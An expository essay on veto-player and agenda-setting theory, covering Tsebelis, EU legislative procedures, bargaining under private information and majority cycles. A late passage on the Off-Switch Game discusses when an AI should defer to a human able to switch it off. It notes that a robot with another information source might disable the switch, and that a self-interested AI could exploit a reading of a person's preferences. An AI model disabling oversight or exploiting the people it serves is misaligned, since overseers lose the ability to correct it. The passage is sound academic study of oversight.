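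C gains nothing from its veto, whatever the fallback, but would gain a lot from the right to propose. If the fallback is (2, 3), C can propose its own ideal point, (2, 0), which is two units from A and two from B. Both accept because the fallback is farther away, at 3.61 units from each of them. C's position in the middle makes its consent easy to get and its ideal point easy for the others to accept.

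French politics shows how an absorbed veto can become effective. French governments can make law by ordinance, which needs the president's signature, or through parliament, where the president has no veto. When the president and the majority belong to the same camp, the majority absorbs the president's veto and the choice of route makes little difference. When a right-wing majority governed under the Socialist president François Mitterrand, he refused to sign its ordinances, and the majority then introduced the same measures in parliament as bills. Mitterrand's veto was effective because his preferences lay outside the majority's, but it could block only the ordinances.

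A referendum can similarly bypass vetoers. If a president may put a question directly to the voters and the result overrides ordinary legislation, the voters replace the legislature as the vetoer. Like Oregon's superintendents, a president can misjudge the voters. Tsebelis gives the example of Charles de Gaulle, who lost a referendum in 1969.

Absorption makes a simple count of vetoes misleading, since two chambers controlled by one disciplined party may amount to a single veto player. But analysts can also see absorption where there is none. Tsebelis expects political parties to appoint judges whose positions lie among their own, so that a constitutional court usually blocks nothing that the parties wouldn't block themselves. Ganghof replies that judges and politicians may share a goal and still want different laws. In Germany, both accept the principle of taxing different kinds of income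 equally, but parties weigh it against revenue, votes and economic efficiency, while the constitutional court looks for a legally defensible rule. As a result, the court has become an important veto player in tax policy.

### Congress, the president and the European Parliament

Tsebelis argues that the US Congress has more power over legislation than the president, because Congress writes the bill and can change it at will, while the president can only sign or veto it. In parliamentary systems, the government usually controls the agenda and parliament mostly approves its proposals. On this view, the names "presidential" and "parliamentary" are misleading, since each refers to the side that doesn't control the proposals.

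Tsebelis illustrates the argument with the Clinton administration's health care plan, which collapsed because congressional committees considered so many contradictory changes to it. This shows that the president couldn't make Congress a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It is weaker evidence that Congress could get what it wanted, because nothing passed. Elsewhere in the article, Tsebelis explains the plan's failure by placing the status quo among the ideal points of the House, the Senate and the president, where at most small changes are possible. If so, his theory implies that the right to propose was worth little to anybody in this case.

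His other evidence, that presidents keep asking for a line-item veto, is more persuasive. A line-item veto would let them strike out parts of a bill and sign the rest, and they would have less reason to ask for one if the ordinary veto gave them much influence over what a bill contains. The argument doesn't apply to every presidential system. Tsebelis mentions Chile, where the president has considerable power over the agenda.

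People complained about having only a veto long before Congress existed. Tsebelis quotes a passage from Livy's history of Rome about the tribunes, who represented the common people and had "only the right of protesting by their veto". According to the passage, the people would never have an equal share in government until they could hold executive office themselves.

The European Union offers a closer comparison, because its Parliament exchanged agenda-setting power for a veto. Under the cooperation procedure of 1987, the Parliament made the last proposal to the Council. If the European Commission, the Union's executive, supported the Parliament's amendments, the Council could accept them by qualified majority but needed unanimity to change them. The Maastricht Treaty introduced the codecision procedure, which gave the Parliament a veto but, on Tsebelis's reading, let the Council make the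 final take-it-or-leave-it offer.

If we put the Parliament at A and the Council at B, with the fallback at (2, 3), the change would move the outcome from (0.39, 0) to (3.61, 0). The Parliament would gain a veto but end up with an outcome much further from what it wanted. With the fallback at (2, 0.5), the same change would barely affect the Parliament.

The conventional view was that codecision made the Parliament stronger. Tsebelis, Jensen and colleagues (2001), in *Legislative Procedures in the European Union*, contrast this with the revisionist view that the Parliament's earlier power over proposals gave it more influence than its new veto. They count how many of some 5,000 amendments succeeded, but the success rate can overstate the Parliament's influence, because a Parliament that expects the Council to refuse may ask for less.

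The Amsterdam Treaty changed codecision again. Tsebelis and Garrett (2000), in *Legislative Politics in the European Union*, describe the Parliament as the Council's equal under the new version. When the two disagree, a joint committee drafts a text that both must accept or reject without amendment. The committee is then the proposer, so its membership and voting rule matter a great deal.

The Council's voting rule affects how often it can agree to anything. Tsebelis (2005), in *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCS*, reports that under the Treaty of Nice, 3.6 per cent of all possible coalitions among 25 member states could pass a decision. A convention on a new constitution proposed a rule that would have raised this share to 22.5 per cent, but Spain and Poland, which had unusually many votes for their populations under Nice, vetoed the plan. The governments later settled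 on a rule that gave about 10 per cent. These figures treat every coalition as equally likely, and Tsebelis concedes that the few coalitions able to pass laws might form very often if governments want similar things.

### How much change, and in which direction

Tsebelis mostly predicts how far policy can move, not in which direction. The direction depends on who holds office and what they want, and researchers often can't establish the exact position of a proposer such as a congressional committee.

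Tsebelis expected countries with many veto players to keep whatever pattern of budget deficits they already had. He cites research by Robert Franzese that fits this, in which Italy kept its high deficits and Switzerland kept its low ones. Both had many veto players, so you couldn't predict from that alone whether a country's deficits would be high or low. Some economists argued instead that many veto players lead to large deficits, because each demands spending for its own supporters.

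Even the predictions about the amount of change are hard to test. If several veto players make change difficult, the United States should pass fewer important laws when different parties control the presidency and Congress. The political scientist David Mayhew counted such laws and found no significant difference. Tsebelis replies that important bills needed support from both parties anyway, because the Senate's filibuster rule required 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. He also cites Sarah Binder, who found that divided government did reduce the proportion of potential laws that passed. These replies are somewhat at odds, because if Binder is right, there is less of a null result for the filibuster to explain.

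In his own study of labour laws in Europe, Tsebelis found that governments whose parties were further apart passed fewer significant laws. Ganghof calculates that the most diverse government passed about one fewer law than a single-party government, and notes that the result would not be statistically significant without four exceptional governments. His more basic worry is that the data place parties on a general left–right scale, which may be a poor guide to what a party wants from a particular law.

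Tax reform after 1986 is an example. When the United States cut its top tax rates, other countries followed, and Mark Hallerberg and Scott Basinger found larger cuts where there was only one veto player. But Labour governments in Australia and New Zealand also made large cuts, although they didn't generally favour lower taxes for the rich. Ganghof attributes this to finance ministers changing their minds about what high rates would do to their economies. If other parties changed their minds too, extra vetoes wouldn't have held up the cuts. Australia did have a second veto player, its Senate, which Ganghof says Tsebelis was wrong not to count for money bills.

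The theory also takes the available policies as given. In *Veto Players and Policy Development*, Hirsch and Shotts (2023) suppose that someone has to spend effort on making a policy good, for example by making it cheaper to run. Everyone values that quality, so a party with ideal point *x* values a policy at position *y* with quality *q* at

*q* − (*x* − *y*)².

Suppose a policy's author has an ideal point of 3.5 and gives up three units of utility for each unit of quality added. A decision-maker with an ideal point of 0 chooses between the author's policy and a fallback at 0 with no quality. By Hirsch and Shotts's formulas, the author offers a policy at about 1.17 with a quality of 1.36, which leaves the decision-maker no better off than the fallback. If a vetoer with an ideal point of −1 must also agree, the author offers a policy at 0.5 with a quality of 1.25. The vetoer gains nothing,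 but the decision-maker gains one unit. If the vetoer's ideal point is −2, the author makes no offer and the fallback stays in place. A veto can therefore benefit someone other than its holder, at least when there is only one author. When authors on both sides compete, Hirsch and Shotts find that moderate vetoers weaken the competition and leave the decision-maker worse off.

Parties without a veto may also matter if time is short. The British House of Lords can delay most bills but not stop them, yet Tsebelis describes how it has killed some by holding them up until an election. His veto-player framework leaves out such cases because it doesn't account for what parties lose by waiting.

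Tsebelis also assumes that a vetoer will accept any improvement on the fallback. Ganghof doubts this for opposition parties, which may lose votes by helping a government succeed. He measures their reluctance with a "sacrifice ratio": the greatest distance from its ideal that a party will accept, divided by the distance between its ideal and the fallback. In the earlier tax example, where the party wants 50 per cent and the fallback is 40, its limit of 60 means a ratio of 1. With a ratio of 0.6, it would accept at most 56. A small coalition party that benefits from staying in government might have a ratio of 1.2 and accept 62, which it likes less than the fallback. To find the highest rate it can get, the government must know the party's ratio as well as its ideal point.

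## What the proposer knows about the vetoer

A government can demand the most its coalition partner will accept only if it knows how much that is. If it isn't sure, it will probably ask for less, which gives the partner a reason to keep its views private.

Take the usual example, with the fallback at 0 and the proposer's ideal at 1. A proposer who knows that the vetoer's ideal is 0.3 offers 0.6, and the vetoer gains nothing. Suppose instead that the proposer knows only that the ideal lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An offer of *p* passes if the vetoer's ideal is at least *p*/2, so an offer of 1 fails half the time and an offer of 0.2 fails one time in ten. If the proposer's loss is the squared distance between the outcome and 1, its expected loss is

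*p*/2 + (1 − *p*/2)(1 − *p*)².

The first term covers refusals, which happen with probability *p*/2 and give the proposer a loss of 1. The second covers acceptances. Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023) calculate in *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* that the best offer is 2/3, which gives the proposer an expected loss of 11/27, or about 0.41.

A vetoer with an ideal of 0.5 now gets 2/3, but would have gotten 1 if the proposer had known its ideal. A vetoer with an ideal of 0.3 refuses the offer. It gains nothing, just as it would have if the proposer had known its ideal, but now the proposer gains nothing either. Only vetoers with ideals above 5/6 would have preferred an offer of 1, so privacy helps most vetoers or leaves them no worse off.

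### Offering a menu

A proposer who is unsure what will pass doesn't have to bet on one offer. Kartik and colleagues let the proposer put up any menu it likes and ask which menu serves the proposer best. In the uniform example, consider a menu that contains everything from some minimum *c* up to 1. Vetoers with ideals below *c*/2 refuse, those between *c*/2 and *c* take *c*, and those above *c* take exactly what they want. The proposer's expected loss works out at

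1/3 + *c*³/6,

which is lowest when *c* is 0. The proposer should therefore offer every option between the fallback and its own ideal, and the vetoer always gets its own ideal. The proposer's expected loss falls from 0.41 with the best single offer to 0.33, so both sides gain from the menu.

Even a proposer with a monopoly on proposals can benefit from letting the vetoer choose from a range of options. Suppose it removed the options between 0.4 and 0.6. Vetoers with ideals between 0.4 and 0.5 would choose 0.4, and those with ideals between 0.5 and 0.6 would choose 0.6. If both groups are equally common, the average outcome stays the same but the outcome is less predictable, which a proposer with squared losses dislikes. If the lower ideals are more common, the average outcome also falls.

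Kartik and colleagues prove that the full menu is optimal whenever higher ideals are no more likely than lower ones throughout the range from 0 to 1. Their more general condition is that

κ*F*(*v*) − *u*′(*v*)*f*(*v*)

never falls as *v* goes from 0 to 1. Here *F*(*v*) is the probability that the vetoer's ideal is below *v*, *f*(*v*) is its density at *v*, and *u*′(*v*) is what the proposer gains from a slightly higher outcome. The number κ is the least curvature of the proposer's utility, so it is larger for a proposer who strongly dislikes risk. In the uniform example the expression equals 4*v* − 2, which rises steadily. A sufficiently risk-averse proposer offers the full menu even if high ideals are more common than low ones.

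The result also holds only if the proposer thinks the vetoer's ideal could be as low as the fallback. Even partial knowledge of the vetoer's ideal can help the proposer. If the proposer can rule out ideals below 0.2, it can drop everything below 0.4 from the menu, because even the most reluctant vetoer will accept 0.4.

### Why an agreeable vetoer gets less choice

The opposite of offering the full menu is to offer only the proposer's own ideal, which Kartik and colleagues call "no compromise". Whether this benefits the proposer depends on how likely the vetoer is to agree. Suppose the proposer's loss is the outcome's distance from 1, so that it cares only about the average outcome. A reluctant vetoer's ideal *v* has density 2(1 − *v*), which makes low ideals more likely, while an agreeable vetoer's has density 2*v*, which makes high ideals more likely.

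With the full menu, the average outcome is 1/3 for the reluctant vetoer and 2/3 for the agreeable one. If the proposer offers only 1, the reluctant vetoer accepts a quarter of the time and the agreeable one three quarters of the time, so the averages are 1/4 and 3/4. The proposer gets the higher average by offering the reluctant vetoer the full menu and the agreeable one only 1. Measured by squared distance, the reluctant vetoer's expected loss is then 0 and the agreeable vetoer's is 1/12.

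Offering no compromise is never optimal for a proposer with squared losses. In the uniform example, a proposer who adds 0.99 to a menu that contains only 1 loses just 0.0001 whenever a vetoer picks 0.99 instead of 1. In return, vetoers with ideals between 0.495 and 0.5, who would otherwise have refused, accept 0.99. The expected gain is about a hundred times the expected loss.

Between the two extremes, the proposer sets a minimum and lets the vetoer choose anything from there up to 1. Kartik and colleagues find that, among menus of this kind, the minimum rises as the vetoer's expected preferences move closer to the proposer's. "Closer" here means that the higher of any two ideals between 0 and 1 becomes relatively more likely. Under some looser definitions, a more agreeable vetoer can get more choice. The minimum also depends on how much the proposer knows. In one of their examples, the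 vetoer's ideal is normally distributed around 0.45. As the spread shrinks towards zero, the minimum rises to 0.9, which is what the proposer would offer if it knew the ideal was 0.45.

This reverses a familiar result about delegation. To benefit from employees' expertise, a manager usually gives more discretion to those with similar aims. In the veto model, the proposer gives discretion only to avoid a refusal, so a vetoer with similar aims gets less. Similarly, a salesperson on commission might show rich customers only the most expensive products, because these customers are likely to buy one even if they see nothing cheaper.

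Kartik and colleagues give the example of a 2007 bill in which Congress funded the war in Iraq but set April 2008 as the deadline for withdrawing American troops. President George W. Bush vetoed it, and Congress replaced the deadline with vague metrics that left him more discretion. The case fits the model, but Congress may also give presidents discretion because presidents know more about running a war. Kartik and colleagues accept that both motives probably operate and that they would be hard to separate in the data.

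### Threats and proof

A vetoer can also choose to reveal something about its preferences. Kartik and colleagues compare their menus with a 1989 model by Steven Matthews, in which the vetoer can make a statement that doesn't directly affect payoffs before the proposer makes a single offer. In the uniform example with squared losses, vetoers with ideals above about 0.79 say they will go along, and the proposer offers them 1. The others threaten a veto, and the proposer offers them about 0.59. The proposer can believe the threat because a vetoer who would rather have 1 than 0.59 has no reason to make it.

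This exchange lowers the vetoer's expected loss from 0.037 to 0.023 and the proposer's from 0.41 to 0.38. Vetoers with ideal points below about 0.29 still refuse, so the full menu is still better for both sides.

Sometimes a vetoer can prove what it wants, as a customer might by showing a payslip. In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) study a proposer who always wants a higher outcome. A vetoer gains nothing by proving its exact ideal to such a proposer, as in the setter model, but it can gain by proving only that its ideal lies in some range. For example, Kartik and colleagues describe a salesperson who would show only the best product to a customer they knew nothing about. If customers who place little value on quality can prove it, the salesperson shows them cheaper products, and no customer is worse off. But if the salesperson would have shown every product without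 any proof, every customer does best by saying nothing.

### A vetoer unsure of its own interests

In the cases so far, the vetoer knows what it wants. But a legislator voting on an obscure tariff may not know which rate would be best for the constituency, and the lobbyist who drafted the bill may also supply the studies. In Kim and colleagues' model, neither side knows the vetoer's ideal at the start, and the proposer also decides what investigation to run, and therefore what the vetoer can learn.

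If the vetoer's loss is the squared distance between the outcome and its ideal, the average of its possible ideals, *m*, determines what it will accept. The expected loss from an offer *p* is the expected loss from the fallback, minus 2*pm*, plus *p*². The vetoer therefore accepts any positive offer up to 2*m*. In the uniform example *m* is 1/2, so a vetoer who learns nothing always accepts an offer of 1, which is the proposer's ideal.

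The veto no longer protects the vetoer as it did in the setter model. A vetoer whose true ideal is 0.1 accepts 1 and loses 0.81, when it would have lost only 0.01 by refusing. Accepting was sensible given the evidence it had, but the proposer had chosen that evidence.

A proposer has more reason to inform a vetoer who might want to move in the opposite direction. Suppose the vetoer's ideal is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. The average is 0, so a vetoer who learns nothing refuses every positive offer. Kim and colleagues show that a proposer with squared losses should reveal only whether the ideal is above −1/3. If it is, which happens two thirds of the time, the ideal averages 1/3 and the vetoer accepts an offer of 2/3. Otherwise the fallback stays in place.

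The proposer's expected loss falls from 1 to about 0.41, but the vetoer's stays at 1/3, the same as if the status quo always remained. The vetoer gains nothing on average from the investigation, even though the information it receives is true and affects its decision. If the vetoer's lowest possible ideal point were −1/3 or higher, the proposer would reveal nothing, because the vetoer would already accept a fairly high offer.

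These results depend on the proposer committing to an investigation and reporting the result truthfully. A proposer who privately knew the vetoer's ideal and could only make claims about it would not be believed, since it wants a high outcome whatever the truth is. The results also depend on the form of the vetoer's losses. If losses are proportional to the distance between the outcome and the vetoer's ideal, the average ideal no longer determines the vetoer's answer, and the proposer may want to provide information even when the vetoer certainly wants some increase. Finally, the model assumes that the vetoer has no information source of its own. A legislator with an independent research office would be harder to keep uninformed.

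### Proposals the vetoer can't judge

A vetoer may also know what it wants but not whether a proposal provides it. In Ali and colleagues' cherry-picking example, eight policies are workable, and a policy worth *x* to the proposer is worth 2 − *x* to the vetoer. Suppose the vetoer can work out a proposal's value only a quarter of the time, and the proposer doesn't know when.

In equilibrium, the vetoer approves about 17 per cent of the proposals it can't judge. If it approved them all, the proposer would submit its own favourite policy so often that the vetoer would lose on average. If it refused them all, the proposer would submit only policies that benefit both sides, and the vetoer would do better to approve. In this equilibrium, the proposer submits a mutually beneficial policy about 84 per cent of the time, but only 34 per cent of proposals pass.

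The expected payoffs are 0.58 for the proposer and 0.1 for the vetoer. If someone picked one of the eight policies at random and put it to the vetoer, the payoffs would rise to 0.90 and 1.03. The proposer would do better to give up its choice, because the vetoer would no longer wonder why it was seeing that proposal. Both sides would also gain if the vetoer could judge somewhat more of the proposals. The vetoer would catch the proposer more often but trust it more when it couldn't check.

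Requiring the proposer to offer a menu can restore some trust, but it can also backfire. If the vetoer can never judge the options and the proposer must offer two, the vetoer is willing to pick one blindly when there are up to six workable policies, compared with three under a single offer. But if the vetoer can judge the options a quarter of the time and there are eight workable policies, requiring two options lowers the approval rate from about a third to about a quarter. With eight policies to choose from, the proposer can still easily find two that suit itself.

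A vetoer who can commit in advance has another remedy. Hu and Lei, in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, imagine an adviser who knows whether a mild or a bold policy is right. Each is equally likely to be right. The policy maker gains 1 from the right policy and loses 3 from the wrong one. The adviser gets 2 from the bold policy and 1 from the mild one, whichever is right. Both get 0 from the status quo.

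If the policy maker approved every proposal, the adviser would always propose the bold policy, which would reveal nothing about the circumstances. With no information from the adviser, the policy maker does best to keep the status quo and get 0. It can do better by promising to approve every mild proposal and to veto each bold one with probability 1/2. The adviser then expects 1 from either proposal and has no reason to lie. If the adviser proposes the right policy, the policy maker gains 1 in mild cases and an average of 1/2 in bold ones, or 3/4 overall. The promise may be hard to keep, because the policy maker has to veto some bold proposals that it knows are right.

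### Comparing the arrangements

The table again uses the vetoer whose ideal is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The fallback is 0, and each party's loss is the squared distance between the outcome and its ideal. The proposer's ideal is 1 in every row except the last, where a faithful proposer wants whatever the vetoer wants.

| Arrangement | Outcome if the ideal is *v* | Vetoer's expected loss | Proposer's expected loss |
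|---|---|---|---|
| Only the vetoer knows *v*; full menu | *v* | 0 | 1/3 |
| Only the vetoer knows *v*; single offer of 2/3 | 2/3 if *v* is at least 1/3, otherwise 0 | 1/27 | 11/27 |
| Both know *v*; single offer | The smaller of 2*v* and 1 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| Neither knows *v*; single offer of 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Nothing ever changes | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faithful proposer who knows *v* | *v* | 0 | 0 |

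With a single offer of 2/3, the vetoer's expected loss is 1/27, of which 1/81 comes from vetoers who refuse and 2/81 from those who accept. When the proposer knows the vetoer's ideal, the expected loss is 1/12. Vetoers with ideals below 1/2 lose as much as they would under the fallback, which contributes 1/24, and those with ideals above 1/2 get an outcome of 1, which contributes the other 1/24.

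A vetoer who doesn't know its ideal and learns nothing agrees to a change every time, but on average does no better than if nothing ever changed. Its expected loss is 1/3. If the same vetoer could choose any outcome, it would choose 1/2 and still have an expected loss of 1/12 because of its ignorance. The other 1/4 comes from the proposer's control over the offer.

The faithful proposer offers *v*, and the vetoer accepts. Taking away the veto would change nothing. The outcome is the same as under the full menu, where the vetoer makes the choice itself.

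### When a faithful proposer should leave the veto in place

Suppose a faithful proposer knows only that the vetoer's ideal outcome is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the proposer had to impose an outcome, it would choose 1/2, and the vetoer's expected loss would be 1/12. If it can make a single offer and the vetoer can refuse, its best offer is 2/3, and the expected loss falls to 1/27. The veto lets the proposer offer a larger change, because a vetoer who wants very little change can refuse.

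Because of the particular numbers in this example, a self-interested proposer also offers 2/3, so the vetoer can't tell from the offer which kind of proposer it faces. The two proposers behave differently only once they learn the vetoer's ideal. If it is 0.3, the faithful proposer offers 0.3 and the self-interested one offers 0.6.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a similar problem in which the proposer can also remove the veto. A robot wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a game of incomplete information, because the human knows what the action is worth and the robot doesn't.

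Suppose an AI is considering moving someone's savings into shares. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the move is worth 10 to the owner and a 20 per cent chance that it is worth −20, perhaps because the owner needs the money for a house next year. Moving the money without asking has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4. If the AI asks first and the owner always answers correctly, the owner blocks the bad move and the expected value is 8, so keeping the veto is worth 4.

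Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with these aims never loses by asking a human who always decides correctly, and that it gains if it thinks the action might be good or bad. But the gain shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If the AI were 99 per cent sure that the move was worth 10, asking would add only 0.2.

Human mistakes can reverse the result. Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with the same probability whether the move is good or bad. With 80 per cent confidence, the AI should still ask as long as the owner is wrong less than a third of the time. With 99 per cent confidence, it should ask only if the owner is wrong less than about 2 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model, in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the value follow a normal distribution with mean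 μ and variance σ², the gain from asking is

σ² × *r* − |μ| × *c*,

where *r* measures how strongly the human's answer responds to the action's true value and *c* is the probability that the human overrides the robot's best guess. A robot should therefore defer when it is uncertain and the human's answers are informative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler would be a poor judge of when to stop it.

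A designer could make the robot very uncertain so that it always defers, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes the robot less useful because it becomes worse at choosing what to propose. The loss in usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also note that their model is limited because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself.

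### If a device could read preferences

None of these models includes a device that reads preferences, but one can infer from them how such a device, perhaps a brain-computer interface, would affect a person who approves an AI's proposals. Suppose the person knows what they want, the AI makes single offers, and the AI then learns the person's ideal from the device. In the uniform example, the person's expected loss falls from 1/27 to 0 if the AI is faithful and rises from 1/27 to 1/12 if the AI has its own ideal at 1, although the person keeps the veto in both cases.

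If a self-interested AI had been offering the full menu, the person would lose even more from the reading: their expected loss would rise from 0 to 1/12. The AI offered the menu only because it didn't know what the person would refuse, so once it knows, it has a reason to withdraw the menu. A faithful AI has no such reason, though it may have less reason to preserve the veto. When a reading makes the AI nearly certain of the person's wishes, it becomes less willing to tolerate the person's mistakes. But if the reading is wrong, the veto may be the only way to correct it.

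It also matters who receives the reading. People who are unsure what they want can benefit even when a self-interested AI sees the reading, provided they see it too. Their expected loss then falls from 1/3 to 1/12. If only the person sees it, the loss falls to 1/27 with a single offer and to 0 with the full menu. A person who can't verify an AI's aims would therefore do better to see the reading themselves and keep it from the AI.

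## Many proposals in succession

A proposer can often make several proposals in succession. An AI that manages savings can suggest a new portfolio every month, and a legislature can amend a law it passed a year ago. If each accepted proposal becomes the fallback for the next one, a proposer may be able to reach an outcome in several steps that nobody would have accepted in a single step. This works very well against a majority but much less well against a single vetoer.

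### Majority cycles

Suppose a non-voting chair makes proposals to a committee of three that decides by majority. There are four options. The rankings below come from *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), the published version of their 2022 paper.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
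| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

The fallback is z, the chair's least favourite. The chair can first propose y, which voters 2 and 3 approve. The chair then proposes x, which voters 1 and 2 prefer to y, and finally w, which voters 1 and 3 prefer to x. After three votes the outcome is w, although all three voters prefer z to w. Each voter has a consistent ranking, but a different pair wins each vote, so the majority's preferences form a circle, which political scientists call a majority cycle.

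In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), McKelvey showed that when policy has two or more dimensions, a proposer can usually find a series of majority votes that leads to the outcome the proposer wants. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), McKelvey proved under weaker assumptions that a chain of majority votes connects almost any two points. The chain can end at a point that every voter likes less than some other available point. When policy has only one dimension, an odd number of voters with single ideal points can't produce a cycle, because the median voter's ideal point beats every other point.

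In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller measure how hard it is for a chair to follow such a chain of proposals. They use the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the voters in half. The smaller the yolk, the harder it is to control the result through the agenda, and moving policy towards the centre is much easier than moving it away. They therefore expect plausible agendas to end somewhere near the middle.

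### Voters who look ahead

McKelvey's 1976 result also assumes that voters never think beyond the current vote. Suppose the chair announces in advance that the committee will vote on y, then x, then w, and the voters work out where each vote leads. In the last vote, w would beat x but lose to y. So once y has passed, approving x leads to w, while rejecting x keeps y. Voters 2 and 3 prefer y to w, so they reject x. The committee ends with y, whereas the same agenda gave the chair w when voters didn't look ahead.

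The chair can do better with a different fixed agenda, x followed by y. In the second vote, y will beat z if x has failed, and x will beat y if x has passed. The first vote is therefore a choice between x and y, and x wins even though a majority prefers z to x.

No fixed agenda lets the chair obtain w. In *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions*, Shepsle and Weingast (1984) found that when voters are far-sighted, a proposer who fixes the agenda in advance can reach only options that the fallback doesn't cover. One option "covers" another if a majority prefers it to the other and every option that beats it also beats the other. Here z covers w, because z beats w and y, the only option that beats z, also beats w.

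### A proposer who adapts

In practice, chairs seldom have to fix every proposal in advance. In Ali and colleagues' model, the proposer sees the result of each vote before choosing its next proposal. This adds flexibility, but the proposer can no longer commit to a later proposal that it won't want to make when the time comes.

The solution to the example starts with the last vote. If the fallback at that vote is z, the chair proposes y, the only option that can beat it. If the fallback is y, the chair proposes x. If it is x, the chair could pass either w or z and chooses w. If it is already w, the chair keeps it.

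With two votes left and z as the fallback, the chair again proposes y. If y passes, the committee will replace it with x in the last vote. If y fails, the committee will replace z with y. A majority prefers x to y, so y passes and the committee ends with x. If the fallback is y instead, the chair proposes x. The committee will end with w if x passes and with x if it fails. A majority prefers w to x, so x passes and the committee ends with w.

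With three votes left and z as the fallback, approving y leads to w and rejecting it leads to x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so y passes. The table gives the final outcome for each fallback.

| Current fallback | One vote left | Two votes left | Three votes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | w | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| z | y | x | w |

The chair makes the same three proposals as with short-sighted voters and gets the same result, but for a different reason. Voters 1 and 3 now support all three proposals because at every stage the alternative to w is x. Both would rather have z and could keep it by agreeing to reject everything, but if z survived until the last vote, the chair would propose y and voter 3 would break the agreement. Ali and colleagues leave open how far lasting voting blocs could weaken a proposer.

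Their general result depends on a condition they call manipulability: for every option except the proposer's favourite, there must be another that both the proposer and a majority strictly prefer. With a finite number of options and no ties in anyone's ranking, the proposer then gets its favourite from any fallback, provided the number of votes is at least one less than the number of options. If the condition fails, at least one fallback prevents the proposer from getting its favourite, however many votes are held. For example, if a majority preferred x to each of the other three options, the committee would never go beyond x, because voters could reject any route to w, knowing that the chair would eventually offer x.

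The condition fails on a line, where the proposer can't improve on any point between its own ideal and the median voter's. With three or more dimensions and preferences that depend on distance, it almost always holds. If policy is at a distance of 1 from the proposer's ideal, moving it 0.01 sideways leaves it only about 0.00005 further away. A majority will prefer some sideways move, and the proposer can add a small step towards its own ideal without losing their votes. A proposer may therefore benefit from tying a simple question to unrelated ones, even if it already has what it wants on those.

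The same thing happens when the votes are about dividing money. Suppose three voters hold $20, $30 and $40, the proposer holds nothing, any two voters can pass a new division, and voters who are indifferent vote yes. In the first vote the proposer can take the $40, because the other two voters lose nothing and so approve. The proposer can then take the $30 in a second vote and the $20 in a third. Far-sighted voters can't prevent this. Working backwards as before, Ali and colleagues find that three rounds of voting are enough for the proposer to take everything whenever a proposal needs no more than two thirds of the voters.

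The proposer also needs a deadline. Suppose bargaining ends only when the chair stops proposing changes or loses a vote. Voters 1 and 2 would like to move from y to x, but they know the chair would then propose w. A majority prefers y to w, so policy stays at y. If policy starts at z, the chair gets y, the same result as with a single proposal. With a deadline, the chair can propose x in the last vote, and voters can trust that policy will stay there. Ali and colleagues prove that an open-ended process never gives this kind of proposer more than a single vote would, and sometimes gives less. A proposer may therefore want to invent a deadline, for instance by declaring a crisis or attaching its proposal to a bill on the debt ceiling.

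They call such a proposer a "dictator", but the term describes an equilibrium in which everyone calculates correctly. They cite less extreme evidence from Congress, where Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler found that committee chairs have disproportionate influence on policy.

### A single vetoer

If every proposal needs one particular person's consent, that person can keep the original fallback by refusing them all. A vetoer who has consistent preferences and looks ahead will approve a proposal only if approving leads to an outcome at least as good for them as refusing does, so they never end up worse off than with the original fallback.

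The dictatorship result for money and other transfers doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to "veto-proof" rules, under which no single voter's support is essential. If *n* voters decide and a proposal needs *q* votes, Ali and colleagues show that the proposer needs at most *n*/(*n* − *q*) rounds, rounded up. For 100 voters, that is three rounds if a proposal needs 60 votes and ten if it needs 90. If it needs all 100, the formula divides by zero and the theorem doesn't apply. McKelvey's cycles have a similar limit. *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties* notes that they extend beyond majority rule to all "non-collegial" rules, which give nobody a veto.

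The committee example shows how much a veto can matter. Suppose a proposal still needs a majority, but the majority must include voter 1. Voter 1 likes z best, so z stays. If voter 3 has the veto instead, the committee moves to y and stops. If voter 2 has it, the committee moves to y, then to x, and stops. In each case the voter with the veto gets their favourite option, which is a better result than a vetoer can usually expect.

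A formula in Duggan and Ma (2017), in *Extreme Agenda Setting Power in Dynamic Bargaining Games*, makes the same contrast without a deadline. A proposer offers divisions of a dollar until enough voters accept one, and acceptance ends the bargaining. Each of *n* voters has a share *q* while the fallback lasts, and a proposal needs *m* votes. If voters care only about their own share, and δ is the weight they put on the future, between 0 and 1, each can expect

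(*m*/*n*)(1 − δ)*q* / (1 − (*m*/*n*)δ).

Suppose three voters have 30 cents each and the proposer needs two of their votes. If the voters care only about the present, the proposer must pay two of them 30 cents each and keeps 40. If δ is 0.9, a voter who refuses keeps 30 cents for now, with weight 0.1, and expects 5 cents later, by the formula, with weight 0.9. That is worth 7.5 cents, so the proposer can buy two votes for 7.5 cents each and keep 85. Voters accept far less than the fallback because each fears being left out next time. If the proposer needs all three votes, *m* equals *n* and the formula gives *q*, so the voters lose nothing, however patient they are.

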